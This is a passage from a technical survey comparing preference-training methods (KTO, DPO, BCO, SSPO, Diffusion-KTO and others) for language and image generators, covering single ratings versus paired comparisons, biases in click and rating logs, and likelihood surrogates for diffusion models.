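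Many datasets use scores from a language model instead of a person, and these scores can be even coarser. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scoring answers from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Comparing answers directly nearly always produced a winner and recovered some of the differences lost in the scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Llama 70B, scoring on a five-point scale, gave a higher score to the answer GPT-4 preferred in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. Comparisons by AI judges can also be inconsistent. *TrustJudge* (2025) found circular preferences among them, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

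### Collecting both

Zhao and colleagues used the comparisons to order the paintings, and fixed the scale with a few paintings whose marks the experts agreed on. With these anchors, two ranking methods gave scores that differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, put both kinds of judgement into one model, called SCoRa. Each item $a$ has a hidden score $\theta_a$, and a rating is a comparison with an imaginary item whose score $\theta_0$ the model learns. For yes/no judgements, this amounts to

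$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(\theta_a - \theta_b), \qquad P(\text{like } a) = \sigma(\theta_a - \theta_0).$$

The threshold $\theta_0$ plays the same role as BCO's shift $\delta$ and, like $\delta$, is the same for every item. Fageot and colleagues prove that the model has a single best estimate, that raising an item's rating never lowers its estimated score relative to the threshold, and that changing one judgement has a limited effect when judgements are bounded. These theorems show that the estimates behave sensibly, but they don't show that a mix of data is better.

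The evidence for mixing ratings and comparisons comes from simulations with 100 items. When the two cost the same and every item mattered equally, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mix. A mix did better than either kind alone when accuracy on the best items counted most and a comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating. In those simulations, the ratings were collected first and used to focus the comparisons on promising items. In one of them, the correlation with the true scores, weighted towards the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either kind alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each kind at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well.

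Ratings alone are poor at distinguishing between excellent items because users like nearly all of them. If two items score 3 and 6 above the threshold, users like them 95.3% and 99.8% of the time, a difference that takes many ratings to detect. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 95.3% of the time.

That simulation had enough budget to rate every item 1,000 times, while an answer in a chat log usually has at most one rating. On real answers, Wang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, their best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and their best model trained on comparisons scored 92.7. Training on ratings and then comparisons raised the score to 93.7, but only with a loss that gave more weight to strong preferences.

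### Likes and dislikes from different prompts

In a product's logs, liked and disliked answers may come from different kinds of prompts. Jung and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes well and codes badly. Suppose users rate 1,000 of its answers to writing prompts and 1,000 to coding prompts, and like 80% of the writing answers and 20% of the coding answers. Someone who saw only the prompts could then guess 80% of the ratings correctly.

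Four out of five coding ratings lower the probability of an answer typical of the model. A generative model can't lower the probability of all its answers to a prompt at once, so some of the lost probability goes to outputs that nobody rated. The model may also learn to avoid features that merely accompany coding, such as terse explanations, on other prompts.

BCO's correction multiplies the loss on each dislike by $p^+(x)/p^-(x)$, which is how many times more common its prompt is among the likes than among the dislikes:

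| Prompts | Likes | Dislikes | Weight of each dislike | Weighted dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 800 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Coding | 200 | 800 | 0.25 | 200 |

Likes and dislikes now balance within each topic, so the topic no longer predicts the rating. To estimate the weights, Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the rating was a like. If the classifier gives a writing prompt an 80% chance of a like, the weight is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. This formula assumes equal numbers of likes and dislikes overall. If the numbers differ, every weight is wrong by the same factor, which changes the balance between likes and dislikes but not between topics.

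In one test of the correction, likes came mostly from one collection of prompts and dislikes mostly from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both a liked and a disliked answer, KTO and uncorrected BCO made the model worse on the second collection, while corrected BCO improved it. In a more natural test on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correction raised a small model's win rate against those answers from 13.8% to 16.2%. With one classifier instead of an average of eight, the win rate rose only to 14.6%.

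The correction's drawback is that it copies the mix of prompts in the liked set. In the example, this cuts coding's share of the total weight from 50% to 20%, although coding is where the model most needs to improve. Reweighting the likes to match the dislikes would instead raise coding's share to 80%. Jung and colleagues also tried this, and it gave the best result on one of three datasets but did worse than no correction on another.

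### Unusual raters

The people who rate answers may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer full of emoji. Of these, 100 are enthusiasts, who rate half of what they read, and 80% of them like the answer. The other 900 rate 2% of what they read, and a third of them like it. The log contains 46 likes and 22 dislikes, an approval rate of 68%, although only 38% of the readers like the answer. KTO with equal weights would make the answer more probable, and collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't help.

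If the developer knows how often each group rates, they can correct the error by giving each enthusiast's rating a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 50, which restores the 380 likes per 1,000 readers. But the estimate is noisy, because the 18 ratings from the other readers carry 90% of the weight. The correction also fails if people rate mainly when they are delighted or annoyed, because the chance of a rating then depends on the opinion itself.

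### Missing clicks

Many products have no dislike button, or one that few people use, so developers count a missing click as a dislike. Suppose 100 users receive a good suggestion and another 100 receive a bad one. Only 30 in each group look at the suggestion, and of those, 80% click the good one and 20% click the bad one. The good suggestion gets 24 clicks and 76 non-clicks, and the bad one gets 6 and 94. KTO with equal weights would lower the probability of both, because both get more non-clicks than clicks. Giving clicks and non-clicks the same total weight solves this. Each click then counts 5.7 times as much as a non-click, so the probability of the good suggestion rises and that of the bad one falls.

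Balancing doesn't help, however, if attention differs between the groups:

| Suggestion | Users who look | Clicks | Non-clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 of 100 | 4 | 96 | 46 |
| Bad | 60 of 100 | 12 | 88 | 138 |

Each click now counts 11.5 times, and training makes the model less likely to produce the good suggestion and more likely to produce the bad one. The developer needs to know which non-clicks came from people who were paying attention.

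### ToolRec

*ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in Xiaobu, an assistant on OPPO phones with over 150 million monthly users. After answering a question, the assistant suggests further queries, such as "Clear device cache" for a slow phone. A 14-billion-parameter language model generates several suggestions at once. The set counts as liked if the user clicks any of them and as disliked otherwise, so a poor suggestion is counted as liked when the user clicks another one in the set. Because obtaining both a liked and a disliked set for the same conversation was impractical, the team used KTO and gave each sample its own weight.

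The first part of the weight depends on the user's usual click rate $c$:

$$w_u = 1 \mp 0.25\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{c - 0.07}{s}\right),$$

with a minus sign for clicked sets and a plus sign for unclicked ones. A quarter of users have click rates above 0.07, and $s$ measures how much click rates vary. The idea is that a non-click from a frequent clicker is probably a real rejection, while a click from someone who rarely clicks is strong evidence of interest.

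The second part, $w_s$, favours suggestions that directly trigger one of 708 phone functions. It is up to 2.25 when the user clicks such a suggestion, depending on the function's popularity, and 0 when the user ignores it. It is 1 for all other samples. The final weight is the larger of $w_u$ and $w_s$ for clicked sets and the smaller for unclicked ones.

This rule cancels half of the first adjustment. A frequent clicker's non-click should count for more than 1, but the rule uses the smaller of the two weights, which is never above 1. Likewise, their clicks never count for less than 1. Only less active users' weights change, to at most 1.25 for a click and at least 0.75 for an ordinary non-click. Even at these limits, training on the last example would still favour the bad suggestion. The zero weight for ignored phone functions is more a product decision than a correction for noise, since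 no number of non-clicks can count against those functions.

Luo and colleagues tested the system on live users from 21 to 27 April 2026, with 5% of traffic for each model:

| Model | Clicks | Click rate | Click rate, frequent clickers | Click rate, rare clickers | Relevant suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1,063,499 | 30.95% | 83.30% | 9.39% | 97.1% |
| Supervised training | 1,069,529 | 30.98% | 83.20% | 9.38% | 95.9% |
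| Plain KTO | 1,100,807 | 31.67% | 84.17% | 9.04% | 95.6% |
| ToolRec | 1,113,871 | 31.98% | 83.58% | 9.45% | 95.7% |

ToolRec received 4.7% more clicks than the original model. Plain KTO received 3.5% more, so the weights added only 1.2% to KTO's total. Plain KTO raised the click rate among frequent clickers but lowered it among rare ones, as one would expect if frequent clickers supply most of the likes. With the original model, they had supplied 17 times as many clicks as the rare clickers. ToolRec brought the rare clickers' rate back to slightly above its original level.

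In a second test the following week, with 2% of traffic per model, ToolRec received 8.2% more clicks than plain KTO. Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the two weeks' results differ by more than ToolRec's gain over the original model in the first week. Another language model judged the relevance of 1,000 recommendations from each system, and all three trained models scored lower than the original. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have gone to suggestions that were less relevant to the conversation.

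## Do single ratings match paired comparisons on text?

Most published experiments create single ratings by splitting pairs, labelling the preferred answer a like and the other a dislike. Training one model on these ratings with KTO and another on the original pairs with DPO shows which loss makes better use of the same judgements. Papers often treat the results as if they also applied to ratings collected individually, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. But a developer with 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers and a million clicks needs to know whether the clicks are more useful for training than the pairs, and splitting the pairs into 20,000 likes and dislikes wouldn't show that.

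### KTO on split pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran the first large tests in 2024. They trained seven models from the Pythia and Llama families, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on a mixture of three public preference datasets. DPO used $n$ pairs, and KTO used the same answers as $2n$ separate likes and dislikes. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with preferred answers from the test data, many of them written by people.

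KTO did about as well as DPO at every size when supervised training came first. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the four Pythia models.

The two larger Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with supervised training followed by KTO. No other method in the study could skip the supervised stage in this way. DPO models that skipped it rambled and sometimes invented whole conversations. Later KTO runs with Llama-3 8B gave a similar result. Skipping the supervised stage raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 10.6% to 11.3% and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 60.2% to 57.9%.

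KTO's gains were largest on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for one pass through UltraFeedback. MMLU tests general knowledge and HumanEval tests programming. In the last row, KTO used only one of the two answers in each pair.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
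| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

Only AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as the judge, so a biased judge can't explain the 13.5-point gap on GSM8K. But DPO is a weak baseline here, because it raised the starting model's average only from 35.9 to 36.1. KTO may have been at a disadvantage too. Every method used DPO's default learning rate, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times higher.

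KTO's settings mattered about as much as the choice between KTO and DPO. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered KTO's GSM8K score from 53.5 to 45.0, and halving the weight on likes lowered its BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5. Most of the comparisons below used identical settings for both methods, so the methods may not have been tuned equally well.

The team also checked GPT-4's verdicts against people's, using Mistral-7B models trained on OpenAssistant, one of the three datasets. Annotators preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, and DPO's in 62.1%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, a difference that wasn't significant. Using GPT-4 therefore didn't inflate KTO's advantage in this test, though its judgements matched the individual human ones only about two thirds of the time.

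### Removing answers from the pairs

Splitting a pair still gives KTO a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, which product logs rarely contain. The last row of the table is therefore closer to real use than the row above it, and the average score fell only from 39.9 to 39.7 with half the data. On OpenAssistant, keeping one answer per prompt removed 72% of the data and lowered KTO's win rate from 65.2% to 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO. This suggests that KTO can work without the second answer, but the margins of error are nearly 4 points, so it doesn't show that KTO is better than DPO.

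Ethayarajh and colleagues then removed 90% of the likes at random and kept every dislike, so 1,000 pairs would leave 100 likes and 1,000 dislikes. They gave each like a weight of 13.33, so that the likes together counted for a third more than the dislikes. A Llama-7B model trained this way still beat one trained with DPO on all the pairs. However, in their earlier tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, preference training had added almost nothing to supervised training, so beating DPO at this size is not very demanding.

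The best balance between likes and dislikes also depended on the data. On the mixture of three datasets, KTO did best when likes had a third more total weight than dislikes, but on UltraFeedback equal totals worked best. When the team removed the dislikes and set $\beta$ to 0.01, KTO's average score was 29.6, almost the same as the 29.7 from supervised training on the same answers.

Random removal leaves likes and dislikes spread over the same kinds of prompts, so these experiments didn't test the imbalance between topics that BCO's correction addresses.

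### Noisy and contradictory labels

KTO's designers expected it to need more data than DPO, and they give two possible reasons why it did well on the same data. One is the small weight KTO gives to surprising labels. The other is how it handles disagreement among annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives A 1% of the time and B 99%. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's ideal model multiplies the ratio of A to B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. This raises A's probability to only 37%, so the model still gives the minority's favourite most of the time. KTO with equal weights keeps moving probability from B to A.

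Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as showing that KTO has a better worst case than DPO. But their theorem compares where DPO stops with the direction KTO moves, and DPO moves in the same direction before it stops. It stops because $\beta$ limits how far the model drifts from the reference model. Whether stopping is a fault depends on why the reference model rarely gives A. If A is a good answer in an unusual style, DPO stops too early, but if A is a badly written answer that a few more annotators happened to prefer, stopping there is useful.

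"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends KTO for binary feedback, especially if likes and dislikes are unequal in number, and for comparisons that are noisy and contradictory. It says DPO should do better with clean, consistent comparisons, because KTO may ignore difficult but correct examples. The paper attributes KTO's good results to noise in public datasets but doesn't measure or vary the noise, so the explanation remains untested.

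### Comparisons by other teams

Researchers who propose a new method usually test it against both KTO and DPO. They have no stake in which of these two older methods does better, so their baseline results are useful evidence.

Jung and colleagues, who developed BCO, split the pairs in UltraFeedback and in Anthropic-HH, a collection of human comparisons. They trained StableLM-2 with 1.6 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, and used GPT-4 as the judge. On Anthropic-HH, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO did. This doesn't fit the noise explanation well, since KTO should do well on human comparisons, but all the methods shared a learning rate that may have been too low for KTO. BCO without its shift $\delta$ also did worse than DPO. With the shift, it beat DPO for StableLM on Anthropic-HH and for Mistral on UltraFeedback, so the two methods were about equal overall.

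Takahashi and colleagues compared RDRO with KTO and DDRO on four chat models. One of their datasets contained 6,750 pairs, which they also split to make 13,500 likes and dislikes. The other had a single rated answer for each prompt, so DPO and SimPO couldn't use it. These are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, averaged over three runs:

| Data | Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
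|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Pairs | SimPO | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |
| Split pairs | KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Split pairs | DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Split pairs | RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| One answer per prompt | KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| One answer per prompt | DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| One answer per prompt | RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |

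Both pairwise methods beat all three single-rating methods on the Qwen models, and lost to all three on the smaller Llama model. On the larger Llama model, DDRO and RDRO were about a point ahead of DPO, and KTO was two points behind. The model family seems to matter more than the size, since Qwen 3B and Llama 3B are the same size and gave opposite results. Takahashi and colleagues instead emphasise that RDRO competes with DPO on the larger models. They trained every model with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a tenth of what KTO's designers recommend, and their tables omit the scores before training. The single-rating methods may therefore have hardly changed the Qwen models.

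On the same split pairs, the three single-rating methods differed clearly only on the largest model, where KTO was more than 3 points behind. DDRO's lead over KTO there is the more independent result, because DDRO competed with Takahashi and colleagues' own method.

### When each prompt has one rated answer

The differences between the single-rating methods were larger on the dataset with one answer per prompt. With Llama 8B, RDRO scored 17.3 and KTO 9.3. KTO also scored only 19.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 61.5% for DDRO and 70.1% for RDRO. The same model had scored 66.8% when trained with KTO on the split pairs.

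Takahashi and colleagues suggest that training is harder without both a good and a bad answer to each prompt. The imbalance between likes and dislikes may also explain much of the failure. The dataset contains 6,088 likes and 9,644 dislikes, so with equal weights the likes would count for only 0.63 times as much as the dislikes in total. KTO's designers recommend a ratio between 1 and 1.5. The paper sets $\alpha$ in DDRO and RDRO to the share of likes but mentions no corresponding adjustment for KTO. In the 2024 experiments, halving the weight on likes cut KTO's score on this benchmark by 22 points.

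Jung and colleagues also simulated ratings from a deployed chatbot. They built three datasets from UltraFeedback, one each from the answers of Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a like and anything lower as a dislike. BCO improved both models they trained on all three datasets, and its prompt correction helped every time. KTO did not improve StableLM on either set of Llama-2 answers.

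These tests are closer to a product's logs than split pairs are, but the ratings still come from a language model with a consistent standard, not from users who rate only when they choose to. The tests also have no pairwise baseline, so they are evidence about which single-rating loss to use but can't show what the developer would have gained by collecting comparisons instead.

### More ratings than pairs

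The best available evidence on quantity comes from a paper about something else. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, trained KTO and DPO as baselines on 1% and 10% of three preference datasets. For general chat, this meant 611 and 6,113 pairs from UltraFeedback. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Data and model | DPO, 1% | KTO, 1% | DPO, 10% | KTO, 10% |
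|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| General chat, Llama 3 8B | 12.1 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Medicine, Meerkat 7B | 8.7 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Medicine, Llama 3 8B | 2.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| Business, Mistral 7B | 15.0 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Business, Llama 3 8B | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

With equal data, KTO scored higher than DPO in 9 of the 12 comparisons, often by less than a point. KTO trained on 10% of the data scored higher than DPO trained on 1% in all six rows of the table, by 1.7 to 11.6 points, but it had about 20 single ratings for every pair that DPO had.

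A ratio of 20 to 1 is realistic, since Lee and colleagues put the cost of an expert comparison at \$10 to \$30, while a click costs a company almost nothing. But the ratings in this experiment were unusually good because they came from split pairs in which a judge had seen both answers. Twenty clicks from users might be worth much less. A fair test, which none of these experiments ran, would use one model and one set of prompts, spend the same amount on user ratings and on comparisons, and tune each method separately.

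### Adding unrated answers to a few pairs

Lee and colleagues' own method, Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), uses a small number of pairs to label many unrated answers. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. During training it estimates how these scores are distributed among the winners and losers of the pairs, and finds the threshold that misclassifies the fewest of them. It treats unrated answers that score above the threshold as likes and the rest as dislikes. The loss then compares each answer with an imaginary one that scores exactly at the threshold, so the threshold works much like BCO's shift $\delta$.

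SSPO trains only on the pairs at first, then lowers their weight until it equals their share of the data, which is about 3% for 611 pairs and 20,786 unrated answers from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. With Mistral, SSPO scored 26.7 using 1% of the pairs and 30.0 using 10%. The best baseline, a method that repeatedly generates and labels its own data, scored 18.2 and 19.1. With Llama 3, SSPO scored 20.7 using 10% of the pairs, against 16.7 for KTO. Using 1%, it scored 14.8, against 14.9 for an older method that trains reward models on their own labels.

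Lee and colleagues prove that a good threshold exists, but their proof requires the scores of winners and losers to be far apart already. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the two averages must be about nine standard deviations apart for the theorem to apply to 611 pairs at 95% confidence. The scores of real answers overlap a great deal, especially early in training, so the case for SSPO depends on the experiments.

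It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the labels. Unlike DPO and KTO, SSPO trained on the 20,786 extra answers, which it could partly imitate. In one of the paper's examples, KTO answers a question about sewing on a button in two sentences, while SSPO gives numbered steps like those in a similar UltraChat answer. But imitation is probably not the whole explanation, because SSPO scored at least 25.6 on Mistral even when the answers labelled as likes had a ninth of the weight of those labelled as dislikes.

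A small test with artificial data raises the same doubt. The researchers trained a model to prefer the shortest of ten random words to the longest, then swapped the labels on half of the training pairs. These labels contain no information about which word is better, yet SSPO was right 75.7% of the time with 10 pairs and 56.3% with 100. SSPO seems to have amplified a tendency the model already had, which additional random labels weakened, although the paper describes the result as robustness to noise.

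### What a win rate measures

Nearly all these results depend on win rates, and there is an argument that methods trained on pairs deserve no other test. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, set two conditions for an evaluation. If two models each always give the same answer to a prompt, a model's score must rise with the chance that people prefer its answer to the other. And if a model behaves like one model 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its score must be the average of theirs in those proportions. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of competitors. They prove that the only evaluations that satisfy both conditions have the form

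$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim q}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $q$ is the competitor and $h$ is any increasing function. With $h(u) = u$, this is the ordinary win rate. Accuracy at ranking recorded pairs fails the second condition, because it counts answers that the model would almost never give.

Zhang and Ranganath also prove that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, and recommend measuring the win rate during training to decide which version of the model to keep. This weakens the theoretical case for BCO, which rests on a bound on the DPO loss. The same problem applies to DPO itself, so the result doesn't favour training on pairs with DPO over training on single ratings.

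The argument starts from paired comparisons. Single ratings instead record the chance that a user likes an answer, and applying the same two conditions to that chance gives the average approval rate, or a version of it rescaled by $h$. Approval rates and paired comparisons can rank models differently. Suppose one model always gives an adequate answer, which 90% of users like. Another gives a brilliant answer that everyone likes 70% of the time, and a bad answer that nobody likes the other 30%. If people always prefer the better answer, the second model wins 70% of direct comparisons but has the lower approval rate, 70% against 90%.

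The ranking of two models can also depend on the competitor they are compared with. Against a third model whose answers are better than the bad ones and worse than the adequate ones, the first model wins every time and the second wins 70% of the time, which reverses their order. The 2024 human evaluation compared KTO and DPO with the dataset's answers and not with each other, so it doesn't show which of the two models' answers people would choose.

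Win rate is a reasonable test for a model trained on likes and dislikes if its users will choose between products. If they will read one answer and either use it or give up, approval rate is more relevant, but the published comparisons rarely report it. Single ratings can estimate a model's approval rate directly, but predicting a win rate from them requires an assumption about how likes relate to preferences, such as the shared scale in SCoRa.

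## What changes when the model's likelihood cannot be computed?

An ordinary chatbot writes one token at a time. The log-probability of a finished answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which can all be computed in a single pass through the model. The losses covered so far need this sum because the log-ratio reward compares an answer's log-probability under two models. Most current image and video generators are diffusion or flow models, and computing the log-probability of their outputs takes too much computation to be practical. Methods for these models instead use a likelihood surrogate, a computable stand-in based on how well the model removes noise.

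### Making an image by removing noise

To train a flow model, take an image $y$, draw random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$y_t = (1-t)\,y + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The mixture is the clean image at $t = 0$ and pure noise at $t = 1$. As $t$ increases, it moves in a straight line with velocity $\varepsilon - y$. The model is a network $v_\theta(y_t, t, x)$, called a velocity field, that receives the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt, and predicts this velocity. Its average squared error on an image is the denoising error:

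$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\big\Vert v_\theta(y_t,t,x) - (\varepsilon - y)\big\Vert^2\Big],$$

where $w(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts.

Suppose an image consists of one number, 2, and the noise is −1. At $t = 0.25$ the mixture is 1.25, and the correct velocity is −3. But an image of 1 with noise of 2 would also give 1.25, and its velocity is +1. Because different images can produce the same mixture, the network's best prediction is the average velocity over all of them. Even a perfect model therefore has some denoising error.

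To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps, often a few dozen. A diffusion model usually predicts the noise $\varepsilon$ instead, which is equivalent because the velocity equals $(\varepsilon - y_t)/(1-t)$. Many diffusion models also add a little fresh noise at each step.

### Why the probability costs so much

When a diffusion model adds fresh noise at each step, it can reach the same picture through many different sequences of noisy images. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* that the picture's probability is a sum over all these sequences, which is impossible to compute.

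A flow model without fresh noise does have a formula. Follow the velocity field from the image $y$ to the noise $z_1$ it would have come from, and call the points on the way $z_t$. Then

$$\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log p_1(z_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(z_t,t,x)\,dt,$$

where $p_1$ is the normal distribution of the noise. The term under the integral is the divergence of the velocity field, which measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart. (It has nothing to do with f-divergences.) An exact value needs one derivative for every number in the image, and even the compressed images that most generators work on contain tens of thousands of numbers. Random estimates are cheaper but noisy. Either way, training would have to repeat the calculation at every point on the path and then send gradients back through the whole path. In *FlowCPO*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) call this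 computationally prohibitive, whereas one draw of the denoising error takes a single pass.

### The denoising error as a stand-in

The substitute for the log-ratio comes from a single denoising step. In a diffusion model, each step draws a slightly cleaner image $y_s$ from a normal distribution around a mean $m_\theta$ that the network predicts. If the trained and reference models use the same variance $\sigma_t^2$, the log-ratio for the step is

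$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid y_t,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s \mid y_t,x)} = \frac{\Vert y_s - m_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert^2 - \Vert y_s - m_\theta\Vert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

The mean depends on the network only through its noise prediction. Averaging over the cleaner images that could lie between $y$ and $y_t$ therefore turns the right-hand side into a weight times the reference model's squared error minus the trained model's. Averaging over noise levels as well gives the surrogate reward:

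$$\tilde r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y) - \ell_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

The surrogate is positive when the trained model denoises the image better than the reference model. In the one-number example, the correct velocity is −3. Suppose the reference model predicts −2 and the trained model predicts −2.5. Their squared errors are 1 and 0.25, so with $\beta = 1$ the surrogate is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Diffusion-DPO and FlowDPO, the usual pairwise methods for image generators, subtract the loser's surrogate from the winner's and use the result in DPO's loss.

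With suitable weights, the negative of a diffusion model's denoising error is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the log-probability, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). But the surrogate is the difference between two models' lower bounds, which can be higher or lower than the true difference between their log-probabilities.

Han, Sun and Lin (2026) work out the error exactly for flow models in *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* They show that

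$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \big[\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y) - \ell_\theta(x,y)\big] + \big[e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y) - e_\theta(x,y)\big],$$

where the residual $e$ is everything that the denoising error misses. Most of it comes from the score, the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest. A model's log-probability depends on its errors in both velocity and score, while the denoising error measures only the velocity.

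They also construct a case in which the surrogate is wrong for every image. The images are points in a plane, spread in a round cloud like the noise. A rotation of speed $a$ is then added to the reference model's velocity field, so that the points swirl around the centre. A round cloud looks the same after a rotation, so the model generates the same distribution as before, and every true log-ratio is zero. But the denoising error goes up, because the straight paths used in training don't swirl. With one choice of weights, the surrogate at the centre is about $-a^2/3$. Read as a log-ratio, its value at $a = 3$ would mean that the central image had become 20 times less probable, although its probability is unchanged.

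### Diffusion-KTO

Li and colleagues apply KTO to one denoising step at a time. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,t}\left[U\!\left(s_y\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t-1} \mid y_t,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{t-1} \mid y_t,x)} - Q_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)\right)\right],$$

where $t$ now counts steps, $s_y$ is $+1$ for a liked image and $-1$ for a disliked one, and $U$ is an increasing utility function. The reference point $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is KTO's estimate from mismatched examples, computed here from the log-ratios of single denoising steps.

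They tried three kinds of utility function. A concave function, like BCO's, gives more weight to images on which the model is doing badly, while a convex one gives more weight to those on which it is doing well. KTO's logistic function $\sigma$, which is concave for gains and convex for losses, worked best.

Applying the utility to each step lets training avoid generating an image and sending gradients back through the whole process. It also changes the loss, because the average of $\sigma$ over steps isn't $\sigma$ of the total. Suppose a liked image has a reward of 4 at one noise level and −2 at another, and the reference point is zero. Applying the utility to the total, 2, would give both levels a weight of 0.105. Diffusion-KTO gives the first level 0.018 and the second 0.105, so it concentrates on the level where the reward is still below the reference point. If the second reward were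 −6, its weight would be 0.002. KTO's tendency to ignore surprising samples thus applies separately to each noise level. A model could learn the layout of a liked image, which it determines at high noise levels, without learning its fine detail.

In Diffusion-KTO, Li and colleagues take the value of a denoising step to be $\beta$ times its log-ratio. This leaves out the term $\beta\log Z(x, y_t)$, which appears when the derivation behind DPO is applied to one step. The normaliser $Z(x, y_t)$ is different for every noisy image, so a reference point shared by the batch can correct only for the term's average.

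The training data were pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of comparisons between generated images. Li and colleagues counted an image as liked if it had won at least once, even if it lost more often than it won. This gave 237,530 likes and 690,538 dislikes. During training they sampled from the two sets with fixed probabilities, so the mix of likes and dislikes didn't depend on the size of each set.

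### Diffusion models that write text

Some language models also work by removing noise. The noise is a set of masks that hide randomly chosen tokens in the answer, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the prompt and the visible ones. To generate an answer, the model starts with every token masked and uncovers them over several steps. The tokens can be uncovered in many orders, so the answer's probability again cannot be computed.

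In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) use the ELBO in its place. For an answer of $L$ tokens, hide $l$ of them at random, add up the log-probabilities the model gives to the correct hidden tokens, and multiply by $L/l$. If the model's log-probabilities for 25 hidden tokens out of 100 sum to −30, the estimate is −120. The average over all values of $l$ and all choices of tokens is the ELBO, $B_\theta(y \mid x)$. Their method, ELBO-KTO, replaces the log-ratio with the ELBO margin

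$$\hat m_i = \hat B_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where the hats indicate averages over 4 or 8 random draws. The loss for a batch of $n$ samples is

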